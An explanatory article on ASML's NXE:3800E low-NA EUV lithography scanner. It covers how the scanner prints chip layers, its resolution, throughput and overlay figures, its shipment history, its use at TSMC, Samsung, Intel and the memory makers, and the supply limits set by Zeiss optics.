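# ASML's NXE:3800E: the low-NA EUV scanner for 2nm-class chips

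## What the NXE:3800E is and how it prints a chip layer

The TWINSCAN NXE:3800E, made by the Dutch company ASML, is a lithography scanner, a machine that projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer, one field at a time. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), close to the X-ray range. According to ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, it serves volume production of 2nm logic chips (mostly processors) and of leading-edge DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. It belongs to the NXE series of "low-NA" scanners. Their numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, is 0.33, compared with 0.55 for ASML's newer High-NA machines, the EXE series. In the *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, ASML describes itself as the world's only manufacturer of EUV lithography systems.

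A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and modern chips can have more than 100, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2023*. To make one layer, a factory deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive resist and passes the wafer through a scanner. It then bakes and develops the resist, which leaves parts of the film bare, and etches those parts away with reactive gases. For some layers, the factory also bombards the silicon with ions to tune its electrical properties. It then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. Turning a bare wafer into a packaged chip takes 18 to 26 weeks. The scanner performs one step of the cycle, but that step largely determines how small the features can be and therefore how many transistors fit on the chip.

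### From tin droplet to printed field

The machine makes its light from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, about 25 micrometres across, into a chamber at 70 metres per second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse then turns the disc into a plasma, which ASML says reaches about 500,000 kelvin. The laser knocks up to 13 electrons off each tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the hot plasma radiates over a broad spectrum that includes the 13.5 nm light. The weak pulse makes the process more efficient by spreading the tin out, so that the main pulse meets a target without a steep change in density.

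ASML gives a general figure of 50,000 droplets a second for its EUV sources. At 70 metres per second, the droplets are 1.4 millimetres apart. The NXE:3800E's droplet rate is probably higher. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, lists a higher droplet frequency and a more powerful carbon dioxide laser among the changes to the scanner's source.

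A curved collector mirror gathers the light and directs it into the scanner. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum and the scanner uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in older scanners. Each mirror carries a stack of thin molybdenum and silicon layers and reflects about 68 to 70% of the light that strikes it, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026). The losses compound, so about 11% of the light remains after six reflections and a little over 2% after ten. An EUV scanner therefore needs a very strong source to deliver a modest amount of light to the wafer.

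The light passes from the collector into the illuminator, a group of mirrors that shapes the beam and sends it to the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern in absorbing material on its surface. The reflected light carries the pattern into the projection optics, which shrink it fourfold and focus it on the resist. The German firm ZEISS supplies these optics.

One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres on a wafer 300 millimetres across, as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* specifies for the whole NXE series. A field can hold one large chip or several small ones. The machine sweeps a narrow strip of light across the field while the mask and wafer move in step (hence "scanner"), then shifts the wafer to the next field and repeats the sweep until it has covered the wafer.

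The NXE:3800E has two wafer stages, the moving tables that carry the wafers. While the optics expose a wafer on one stage, sensors measure the next wafer on the other. When the exposure ends, the stages change places. The scanner uses the measurements to adjust its optics and stage movements for each wafer. A machine with one stage would have to stop printing to measure, so more careful correction would slow production.

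### Resolution and double patterning

Engineers express the fineness of a pattern as its half-pitch. In a row of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of its neighbour. Half of that distance is the half-pitch, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure:

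smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

In ASML's equation *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, the factor k1 stands for everything in the process apart from wavelength and aperture, including the angles at which light reaches the mask, the behaviour of the resist, and the corrections that engineers build into the mask design. A lower k1 means finer lines, but 0.25 is the physical limit.

For the NXE:3800E, the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture is 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 40.9 nm. A k1 of 0.32 then gives a half-pitch of 13.1 nm, close to the 13 nm resolution ASML quotes for its NXE machines. The physical limit, a k1 of 0.25, would give 10.2 nm, so better resists and masks can gain only about 3 nm more. In production, factories will usually stay above 13 nm because they need some tolerance for small errors in focus and exposure.

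The same formula explains why chipmakers moved to EUV. The sharpest scanners of the previous technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their physical limit is a half-pitch of about 36 nm. To print finer patterns, chipmakers had to build one layer from several exposures, each with its own mask. EUV let them go back to a single exposure for many of those layers.

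At 2nm-class nodes, the densest layers can run into the resolution limit of low-NA EUV. For example, a single exposure at 0.33 NA and a k1 of 0.32 cannot resolve lines at a pitch of 22 nm, or a half-pitch of 11 nm. The chipmaker can instead use double patterning, which puts every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. Each mask then has a pitch of 44 nm, well within the scanner's range, and the second exposure places its lines in the gaps between the lines of the first. Double patterning needs an extra mask and extra process steps. Part of ASML's case for High-NA, made in *TWINSCAN EXE:5000*, is that a single exposure at 0.55 NA can replace it.

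Double patterning also makes the chip more sensitive to misalignment. If one exposure prints all the lines, a small shift moves them together and leaves the gaps unchanged. With two exposures, every gap depends on where the second set of lines lands. In the 11 nm example, a 1 nm shift widens the gap on one side of each line to 12 nm and narrows the other to 10 nm, a 9% error before any other fault in the process. Engineers call the alignment between separate exposures overlay. It matters for single exposures too, because each layer has to connect with the one beneath it, but with double patterning it also affects the spacing of lines within a layer.

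### Dose, rated throughput and matched-machine overlay

Dose is the light energy the scanner delivers to each square centimetre of wafer, in millijoules (mJ/cm²). At 30 mJ/cm², the dose ASML uses to rate the NXE:3800E, a full field of 8.58 square centimetres receives about 257 millijoules. The dose a layer needs depends on the resist and the pattern. With the same light source, a higher dose takes longer to deliver, so a scanner's speed figure means little unless the dose is also given.

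A scanner's rated throughput is the number of wafers it exposes per hour under the maker's stated test conditions. For the NXE:3800E, Maas and colleagues give these conditions as 96 full fields per wafer, a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and a clean collector. The 96 fields evidently include some that extend past the wafer's edge, because 96 fields of the maximum size would cover 824 square centimetres and a 300-millimetre wafer has an area of only 707. A clean collector is a favourable condition, because tin from the source gradually dulls this mirror. The rating, about 195 wafers per hour at launch and 220 in the full specification, is therefore useful for comparing machines but does not predict a factory's output. ASML rates the High-NA EXE:5000 at a dose of 50 mJ/cm², so comparing its throughput with the NXE:3800E's requires care.

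Matched-machine overlay is the alignment error between successive layers printed by different scanners. A large chip factory owns many scanners, and it loses flexibility if a wafer must return to the same one for every critical layer. ASML tests each new machine by printing on reference wafers that already carry an etched pattern and measuring the offset between the printed and etched patterns. The specification for the NXE:3800E is 0.9 nm or less. Misalignment on a real product can be larger because etching, heating and film deposition distort the wafer between exposures.

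### What "2nm" refers to

The name "2nm" refers to a generation of chip technology, also called a node; ASML's *EUV lithography systems* uses the two words interchangeably. The resolution formula shows that it cannot be the width of the lines on the chip, because a machine built for 2nm production has a single-exposure limit of 13 nm, and ideal double patterning would only halve that. TSMC in Taiwan calls its version N2, Samsung in South Korea calls its version SF2, and the American company Intel calls its version 18A. These are separate manufacturing processes, and the similar labels do not mean their features are the same size.

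Chipmakers print most layers of a 2nm-class chip on DUV scanners and reserve EUV for the most intricate ones, where the pattern is finest. ASML says DUV machines print most layers in microchips. That statement covers all chips, including the many simple ones that need no EUV, but the same is true at the leading edge, and ASML presents the NXE:3800E as a complement to its DUV immersion scanners. A factory that buys more EUV scanners still needs DUV capacity to finish its wafers.

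### The product line and the first shipments

ASML introduced the 0.33 NA platform in 2013. After the early NXE:3300B and NXE:3350B came the four models that span the period of volume production:

| Model | Logic nodes it serves |
|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 7nm and 5nm |
| NXE:3400C | 7nm and 5nm |
| NXE:3600D | 5nm and 3nm |
| NXE:3800E | 2nm |

All four have the same wavelength and aperture, so the formula gives them the same basic resolution. ASML improved speed, overlay and image quality from one model to the next. In *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, Paul van Gerven described the NXE:3800E as the first low-NA scanner with wafer stages that ASML had developed for High-NA machines. ASML's 2023 roadmap named an NXE:4000F as the successor, but the plan has since changed. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists an NXE:3800F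 for about 2027.

Accounts of when the NXE:3800E arrived differ, partly because they refer to different events. ASML had planned the first shipment for the fourth quarter of 2023, and by June of that year its engineers had assembled the first complete machine and were integrating its parts. No delivery was reported that quarter. On the results call of 24 January 2024, ASML's finance chief Roger Dassen said the model would raise average selling prices in 2024 (AllMind AI, *ASML Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, 2024). The 2023 annual report, published the following month, still called the NXE:3600D the latest generation of low-NA scanner.

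On 12 March 2024 ASML announced that it was installing the first NXE:3800E in a chip factory. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reported that the machine was delivered that week, but the announcement was about its installation. In an April interview transcript from ASML (2024), Dassen said that the company had shipped the first machine to a customer in the first quarter of 2024. The launch was therefore about one quarter late.

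ASML shipped that first machine for qualification, in which the customer checks that a new tool meets its requirements before using it in production. Christophe Fouquet, then ASML's incoming chief executive, told analysts that the company expected the model to make up most of its low-NA shipments in the second half of 2024 (Insider Monkey, *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). Machines with the full 220-wafer specification followed in 2025, when ASML also began upgrading scanners already in customers' factories to the same level.

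## How fast and how accurately it works

ASML rates the NXE:3600D, the previous low-NA model, at 160 wafers per hour. The NXE:3800E started at about 195 and reaches 220 after a productivity upgrade, 37.5% more than the NXE:3600D. All three ratings assume a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and 96 full fields per wafer, so they are comparable.

In 2022, after a briefing by ASML's Mike Lercel, SemiWiki reported that the NXE:3800E would start above 195 wafers per hour and reach 220 with throughput upgrades.

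### Exposing and moving

A scanner spends part of its time on each wafer exposing fields, and the rest turning the stages around between fields and replacing the finished wafer with a new one. The strength of the light limits how fast the scanner can sweep across a field, because every point has to receive its full dose.

Two ratings for an older model, the NXE:3400C, can be used to estimate how much of the time per wafer is exposure and how much doesn't depend on dose. ASML specifies at least 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 at 30 mJ/cm², or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds. If exposure time is proportional to dose, a wafer at 30 mJ/cm² needs about 16.5 seconds of exposure, and the other 10.2 seconds don't depend on dose. The estimate is rough because both ratings are minimums and the stages may already limit scan speed at the lower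 dose.

The fixed time explains why a higher dose lowers throughput less than proportionally. On the NXE:3400C, a 50% higher dose cuts throughput by 21%, compared with 33% for a machine that spent all its time exposing.

### What ASML changed

ASML needed more light to shorten the exposure. Maas and colleagues list the stronger laser, the higher droplet frequency and a new tin-handling system called the Cold Flow Module. By June 2023 the new source had produced more than 500 W of EUV at the intermediate focus, the point where light enters the scanner's optics. The faster and more frequent droplets also raised conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV, by 10%. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives a rate of 60,000 droplets a second for the latest commercial sources, compared with the general figure of 50,000. At that rate, each droplet contributes about 8 millijoules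 to a 500 W output.

Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography*, attribute the full gain of 60 wafers per hour to the increase in source power. They also mention a better collector and improved plasma control. A better collector can raise throughput substantially by itself. In late 2022 ASML fitted an NXE:3600D with a more reflective one and ran the scanner at 185 wafers per hour at the standard dose, only 10 below the NXE:3800E's launch rating.

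More light increases throughput only if the stages can move fast enough to use it. The NXE:3800E has wafer stages that step and scan faster, a mask stage with higher acceleration, and a quicker wafer handler, the robot that loads and unloads wafers. If exposure takes 8 to 10 of the 16.4 seconds spent on each wafer, each of the 96 sweeps lasts about a tenth of a second. In that time the mask must travel at least 132 millimetres, four times the length of the field, at about 1.3 metres per second. It then stops and reverses for the next field. By June 2023, ASML had put the upper part of the machine through more than 50 million cycles at the higher acceleration. If one cycle is one sweep, that is about 100 days of continuous work at 220 wafers per hour.

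According to ASML, the NXE:3800E and the High-NA EXE series share the same source and the same bottom module, which contains the wafer stages and wafer handler. Their projection optics differ because the machines have different apertures. High-NA optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in the scanning direction instead of fourfold, which halves the field to 16.5 millimetres in that direction. A High-NA scanner therefore needs about twice as many fields to cover a wafer, and ASML developed faster stages to recover some of the lost time. On the low-NA NXE:3800E, which exposes full-size fields, the same stages raise output.

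The extra power also makes accuracy harder to maintain. The mirrors absorb some of the light, heat up and change shape slightly, which distorts the image. ASML added manipulators to the projection optics to counteract this and improved the thermal stability of the clamp that holds the mask. Shintake (2024) points out in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* that some infrared light from the drive laser also travels through the optics and warms the wafer, which affects overlay.

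### Why the launch rating was 195

Maas and colleagues write that ASML planned to introduce the NXE:3800E in a 400 W configuration. Each exposure takes 25% longer at 400 W than at 500 W. If exposure fills 62% of the upgraded machine's cycle, as in the estimate for the NXE:3400C, the cycle grows from 16.4 to 18.9 seconds and throughput falls to about 191 wafers per hour. If exposure fills half the cycle, throughput falls to 195.

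The lower source power is therefore enough to explain the launch rating. This is an inference, since Maas and colleagues do not link the two figures. They also describe their power levels as orders of magnitude.

Under the same two assumptions, an upgraded NXE:3800E would expose roughly 155 to 165 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm², the dose ASML uses to rate its High-NA scanners.

### Where the light goes

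About 0.3% of the source's 500 W reaches the wafer. At 257 millijoules per full field, 96 fields take 24.7 joules, which averages 1.5 W over 16.4 seconds. The true figure is slightly lower because some of the fields overhang the wafer's edge.

Part of the loss comes from timing, because the scanner uses light only while it sweeps a field. The average power during exposure is therefore higher, at about 2.4 to 3.0 W.

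The mirrors account for most of the rest. Shintake counts four mirrors in the illuminator and six in the projection optics of current EUV scanners, and assumes that each reflects 65% of the light. Ten reflections would pass 1.3%, or 6.7 W out of 500. The mask is an eleventh mirror, and a similar loss there would leave about 4.4 W. Small differences in reflectivity change this estimate a lot. At 70% per mirror, eleven reflections would pass almost 10 W. The sweep also wastes some light, because the strip has to start before one edge of the field and finish beyond the other.

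The losses before the intermediate focus are even greater. Shintake puts the mains power needed to generate EUV in a current scanner at about 1 megawatt, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives up to 40 kilowatts for the laser system. On these figures, the wafer receives between one and two millionths of the electrical power.

Removing mirrors would save most of that energy. Shintake proposes a scanner with two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projection optics, which would pass 18% of the light and need only a 20 W source for 100 wafers per hour. But the design exists only as a simulation. With a 20-millimetre field, its aperture is 0.2 and its resolution is 24 nm, which is too coarse for the densest layers of a 2nm-class chip. ASML reports that it has instead cut energy use per wafer pass by 57% since 2018, when it shipped its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing.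 It aims to cut it by a further 30 to 40% over the next five to ten years.

### From rating to factory output

ASML first showed the full 220 wafers per hour in its own factory in the third quarter of 2024, according to a company results interview (ASML, 2024). It first upgraded a customer's machine in the first quarter of 2025, according to that quarter's interview (ASML, 2025). On the investor call for the same quarter, ASML (2025) said that all new NXE:3800E systems now shipped at full specification. By mid-2025, it had completed most of the upgrades in the field (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*).

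These upgrades provide some evidence that the machines reach their rated throughput outside ASML's factory. ASML attributed part of its higher gross margin in early 2025 to EUV systems meeting productivity milestones at customers' sites. Meeting a milestone doesn't show that a machine can sustain the rate for months, though, and the best public data on sustained output come from the NXE:3600D.

At its rated speed, an NXE:3600D would expose 3,840 wafers in 24 hours. Maas and colleagues report that a machine passed 3,000 in one day for the first time in February 2022, and that one averaged more than 2,900 a day over a week that June. These records are 78% and 76% of the rated output. Typical machines did much less. In 2022, 51 EUV scanners exposed more than half a million wafers each, which requires an average of 1,370 a day. ASML had shipped 181 NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D scanners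 by the end of that year, although some arrived too late to reach half a million.

Downtime explains only part of the gap. SemiWiki puts the NXE:3600D's availability at about 93%, which would still allow 3,570 wafers a day at the rated speed. Factories also lose output when a scanner waits for wafers, when tin dulls the collector, and when a layer needs more than 30 mJ/cm².

An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, about 14 times as much as a photon in a DUV scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 photons strike each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. Random variation in the number absorbed roughens the edges of lines and can leave a contact hole closed. Shintake cites a required failure rate below 3 in 100 billion contacts for large-scale logic production. Chipmakers can reduce the relative variation by raising the dose, but this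 slows the scanner.

The pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the mask, also reduces the light. Light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back, so a pellicle that transmits 90% on each pass removes 19% of the light. That would lower an upgraded NXE:3800E from 220 to between 190 and 200 wafers per hour. The published test conditions do not mention a pellicle.

At its rated speed, the NXE:3800E would expose 5,280 wafers a day. The best NXE:3600D achieved 78% of its rated output, and if the best NXE:3800E did the same, it would expose about 4,100 wafers a day. This is a projection from the older model because ASML's public figures for the NXE:3800E are hourly ratings.

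### Overlay

The NXE:3800E's limit for matched-machine overlay is 0.9 nm in ASML's acceptance test on etched reference wafers. The limit was 1.1 nm for the NXE:3600D and 1.5 nm for the NXE:3400C.

At the launch in March 2024, Tom's Hardware gave the overlay as less than 1.1 nm, while van Gerven reported 0.9 nm and attributed 1.1 nm to the older model. ASML's slides match van Gerven's figures. "Less than 1.1 nm" is accurate but understates the specification, because it describes only an improvement on the older model. A later roadmap article by Tom's Hardware repeats "less than 1.1 nm" in its text but lists 0.9 nm in its table.

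The specification is a maximum, and individual machines can do better. The best NXE:3600D results, from ASML's factory and a customer's site, were between 0.6 and 0.8 nm, so some older scanners already met the new limit that every NXE:3800E has to meet.

The errors are larger on real products. ASML designed the NXE:3800E to support an on-product overlay of 1.4 nm, down from 1.7 nm for the NXE:3600D. The 1.4 nm figure is the average error plus three standard deviations, so it covers nearly all the measured points on a wafer. In double patterning with 11 nm gaps, a 1.4 nm error would change a gap by 13%.

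*Affordable EUV Lithography Supporting Logic and DRAM Roadmaps into the Next Decade* (Storms, 2025) gives the improvement in overlay as 13%, but both pairs of figures above imply about 18%. Storms, a product manager at ASML, does not say which type of overlay he means, which could explain the difference. Rounding could also explain it, because a tenth of a nanometre is large relative to these figures.

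### Beyond 220 wafers per hour

In ASML's annual report for 2025, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said throughput had risen from 160 wafers per hour on the previous model to 230 on the NXE:3800E. Tom's Hardware, citing an updated ASML roadmap, also says the NXE:3800E can be upgraded to 230. On the call about the same year's results, however, ASML still gave the figure as 220 (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*). Both figures fit the formal specification, which is 220 or more. But Fouquet gave no dose or field count for the 230, so 220 is the safer figure for comparisons.

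The next low-NA model is the NXE:3800F, which Dassen, in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, names among ASML's main development projects of 2025. Tom's Hardware lists these targets for it and its successors:

| Model | Expected | Matched-machine overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | 2024–2025 | ≤0.9 nm | ≥220 |
| NXE:3800F | 2027–2028 | ≤0.9 nm | ≥260 |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | ≤0.8 nm | ≥300 |
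| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | ≤0.7 nm | ≥330 |
| NXE:4600 | about 2031 or later | not announced | ≥400 |

The later targets depend on a much stronger source. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated 1,000 W of EUV, mainly by raising the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second. The higher rate alone would lift a 500 W source to about 830 W, so each droplet must also have yielded about 20% more light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* explains that the new method uses three laser pulses per droplet. One flattens the tin, another thins it out, and the main pulse turns it into plasma.

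ASML links this source to a throughput of about 330 wafers per hour, or 10.9 seconds per wafer. By the earlier estimate, doubling the power from 500 to 1,000 W without shortening the moving time would give only 295 to 320 wafers per hour, and even that would require the stages to scan twice as fast. ASML is therefore also developing new wafer and mask stages, optics that transmit more light, and a better way to remove tin debris. The industry will need pellicles and resists that suit the higher power.

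Reports about the demonstration gave 2030 as the date for a production machine, but the roadmap table lists 330 wafers per hour for 2032–2033, which looks more realistic. ASML's spokesperson told heise online that the 1,000 W result was a research milestone, not a commercial one. The step to 500 W took about three years, from a prototype source in 2022 to the first 220-wafer-per-hour machine at a customer in early 2025, and it needed fewer changes to the rest of the scanner. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, said the test system ran at 1,000 W under the same requirements as a customer's machine, which suggests that much of the remaining work lies outside the source.

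ASML has not confirmed that the new source will fit existing machines, so NXE:3800E owners cannot yet count on getting it as an upgrade. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that from about 2030, ASML plans to build all its EUV scanners on a single platform that can take different optics. That would extend the sharing of parts that began with the NXE:3800E's stages and source.

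## Which factories use it, and why supply is short

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make 2nm-class chips in volume and buy their EUV scanners from ASML. Chipmakers seldom say which scanner model they use for which process, and ASML did not name the factory that received the first NXE:3800E. Most links between the scanner and a particular process are therefore inferences from dates and specifications.

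ASML's product mix is the best general evidence of which factories use the NXE:3800E. In July 2025, Dassen told analysts that the model made up most of that year's low-NA shipments and would account for all of them in the second half, according to the call transcript on Equibles. A chipmaker that received a new low-NA scanner in late 2025 therefore almost certainly got this model.

A delivery doesn't show which chips the machine will print, though. In July 2026 ASML said its logic customers were adding capacity at 3nm, 4nm and 5nm while ramping up 2nm. The roadmap published by Tom's Hardware lists the NXE:3800E for both 3nm and 2nm logic, so a new scanner at TSMC may be used for 3nm AI processors.

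### TSMC N2

TSMC has said that N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, at its Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites in Taiwan. It very likely uses the NXE:3800E for N2, but this is an inference from the dates. ASML shipped the first machine in early 2024, which left more than a year for qualification, and TSMC was expanding its leading-edge capacity when ASML switched its low-NA output to the new model. The dates don't show how much of N2 production relies on the NXE:3800E, because TSMC also owns many older NXE scanners with the same basic resolution, and some of them could print N2 layers too.

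TSMC does not publish the number of EUV layers in N2, but at an engineering conference in December 2024 it described printing M1, one of the lowest wiring layers, with a single EUV exposure and a single etch. This avoids double patterning on a dense layer and saves several masks. For the later A16 and A14 processes, TSMC plans to rely on low-NA scanners and multiple exposures, so it will continue to need machines of this type.

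### Samsung SF2

Samsung began mass production of SF2 in the second half of 2025, and Korean press reports place the first line at Hwaseong, south of Seoul. An early product is the Exynos 2600 phone processor. The link to the NXE:3800E is again inferred from dates and the machine's specification.

Sales figures are less helpful for Samsung than for a company that makes only logic chips, because Samsung also uses EUV for DRAM. 박 (2026) reports in *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* that Samsung is investing in both its contract chipmaking business and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. South Korea accounted for 45% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but that share also includes DUV scanners and purchases by SK hynix.

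Samsung has not published SF2's EUV layer count or said which layers need two exposures. But the scanner's resolution is 13 nm, so any layer with lines at a pitch below 26 nm needs more than one low-NA exposure.

### Intel 18A and power wiring on the back

Intel makes 18A chips in Oregon, where it developed the process, and at Fab 52, a new factory in Chandler, Arizona. In October 2025, Intel said Fab 52 was operational and would reach high-volume production by the end of the year. The first major 18A product is the Panther Lake laptop processor, which Intel sells as Core Ultra Series 3.

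ASML has confirmed that Intel uses low-NA EUV for 18A. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had also qualified some 18A layers in Oregon on High-NA machines, with yields that match those of the NXE platform. The comparison implies that Intel prints the same layers on NXE scanners, but "NXE" covers every low-NA model. In December 2025, press reports on Fab 52, an 18A factory, counted at least four low-NA scanners there, including at least one NXE:3800E, but they don't show which layers it prints.

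Intel has reduced the need for double patterning on 18A by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. In a conventional chip, all the wiring sits above the transistors in a stack of metal layers. The lowest layers have the finest lines and carry both signals and power. Power lines have to be wide, because thin wires have high resistance and lose voltage, so they take space from the signal lines.

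Intel calls its solution PowerVia. Intel builds the transistors and the front wiring, bonds a second wafer on top for support, turns the pair over and removes most of the original silicon. It then forms the power lines on the exposed side, where small vertical connections link them to the transistors. These lines are coarse enough for DUV scanners to print.

Moving power lines to the back of the chip leaves more room for signal lines on the front. In a simplified example, a strip 180 nm wide fits six lines at a pitch of 30 nm. If one of them carries power, five remain for signals. Once the power line moves to the back, those five can spread out to a pitch of 36 nm with no loss of connections. In 2023, Intel reported the same change, from 30 to 36 nm, for the lowest metal layer of a test chip made with its older Intel 4 process.

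For the NXE:3800E, a pitch of 30 nm corresponds to a k1 of 0.37 and a pitch of 36 nm to 0.44. The machine can print either in a single exposure, but 30 nm leaves less tolerance for error, so a chipmaker might use two exposures to regain some. At 36 nm, one exposure is much more likely to be enough, which saves a mask and halves the scanner time for the layer. To use the wider pitch, Intel has to bond and thin every wafer.

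N2 and SF2 keep their power wiring on the front. TSMC plans to move it to the back with A16, and Samsung with SF2Z, a later version of its 2nm process.

### The memory makers

Memory accounted for 31% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2025 and 49% a year later. These figures include DUV scanners, but EUV contributed to the growth. In July 2026 ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% that year, compared with a little over 25% for advanced logic made by contract chipmakers.

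On ASML's July 2025 call, Fouquet said the NXE:3800E was helping DRAM makers replace several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure, which lowers cost, shortens production and improves yield (Equibles). ASML has not named these customers. Tom's Hardware lists the machine for two recent DRAM generations, 1B and 1C.

The largest known order came from the South Korean memory maker SK hynix in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the order, which it calls a record, is worth $7.9 billion and covers roughly 30 EUV systems over two years. If all of them are low-NA machines for 2026 and 2027, SK hynix will take about a fifth of ASML's planned output. Most are probably NXE:3800Es, because ASML plans to start shipping the NXE:3800F in 2027 but to reach full volume only in 2028.

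Micron, the third large DRAM maker, introduced EUV with its 1-gamma generation. The timing suggests that it uses the NXE:3800E too, but neither Micron nor ASML has said so.

### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, ASML's Fouquet said that advanced customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity than they had added in 2024, with about the same number of systems, because each NXE:3800E did more work (Equibles).

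The throughput ratings support this. If a quarter of the low-NA scanners shipped in 2024 were NXE:3800Es at the launch rating of 195 wafers per hour and the rest were NXE:3600Ds at 160, their average would be 169. The same number of machines at 220 would provide 30% more capacity. The 2024 mix is an assumption, but it fits ASML's expectation that the new model would dominate only in the second half of that year.

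An analyst on the call asked why ASML was selling fewer EUV machines than investors had expected. Dassen replied that customers had chosen more NXE:3800Es and fewer NXE:3600Ds, so they needed fewer scanners to get the capacity they wanted. Fouquet said ASML was preparing for growth in 2026 but could not yet confirm it.

Demand then rose much faster than ASML had expected. The table gives its EUV sales, including High-NA machines:

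| Period | EUV systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | Tom's Hardware |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 | Tom's Hardware |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 15 | estimate from revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17 | HardverFokusz.hu |

The second-quarter estimate is based on EUV revenue of €3.8 billion and assumes the same average revenue per machine as in the first quarter, when 16 systems brought in just over €4.1 billion. The third-quarter figure comes from *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), a short report on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, and is less reliable than a figure from ASML.

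On these figures, ASML sold about 48 EUV systems in the first nine months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. At least three were High-NA machines, so at most about 45 were low-NA. To meet its forecast of around 65 low-NA scanners for the year, ASML would have to sell about 20 in the fourth quarter. That would be a steep rise, but the company expects total sales to grow from €11.7 billion in the third quarter to between €14.2 billion and €15.2 billion in the fourth.

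### Capacity plans

ASML has raised its production plans several times in 2026. In April, it planned at least 60 low-NA systems for the year and at least 80 for 2027. By July, it expected to ship around 65 in 2026 and to increase capacity by about 30% in 2027, which implies roughly 85 machines. It was also investigating a further 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110.

In October, Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' demand and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the extra 30% in 2028, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. Some customers had also asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030.

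In July, ASML planned the 2027 increase but was still studying the one for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* describes both as plans announced that month.

The shortage that ASML describes depends partly on customers' forecasts, which can change. Chipmakers enquiring about 2030 have not yet placed orders for that year, and a chipmaker that fears a long queue has a reason to ask early. But by July, firm orders nearly filled ASML's low-NA capacity for 2027, and it had received a significant number for 2028. Chipmakers also can't inflate demand by placing the same order with several suppliers, as often happens in other shortages, because ASML has no competitor in EUV.

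ASML attributes the demand mainly to AI, which needs advanced processors and large amounts of memory. Chipmakers have signed long-term agreements with their own customers, which makes them more confident about building factories. New processes also use EUV on more layers, so demand for scanner time can grow faster than the number of wafers.

### The limit set by Zeiss

ASML cannot raise output by itself, because it assembles scanners from parts made by other companies. Its only supplier of optics is Carl Zeiss SMT, a division of ZEISS. James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, reports that ASML's annual report for 2025 identified the division's capacity as a limit on ASML's production of lithography machines.

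Each low-NA scanner needs six mirrors for its projection optics alone, so ZEISS has to deliver 390 of these mirrors a year for 65 scanners, 510 for 85, and 660 for 110. ZEISS also makes optics for ASML's DUV scanners, and ASML wants to build 30% more immersion machines in 2027.

ZEISS is expanding its site at Oberkochen in southern Germany. The first new building opened in July 2026, four years after construction began at the site, according to James. A building started in late 2026 would not add capacity until about 2030 if it took as long. Extra output in 2027 and 2028 must therefore come mostly from buildings that already exist or are nearly complete.

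ASML's own factory space appears to be a smaller problem in the short term. The company said on its July 2026 call that the increases then under discussion needed no new clean rooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). For the longer term, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

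The optics limit is somewhat flexible. ASML raised its 2026 forecast from at least 60 to around 65 low-NA systems within three months and credited its supply chain, factories and installation teams. But ASML has not said how many sets of optics ZEISS can deliver each year, so outsiders cannot calculate a maximum number of scanners.
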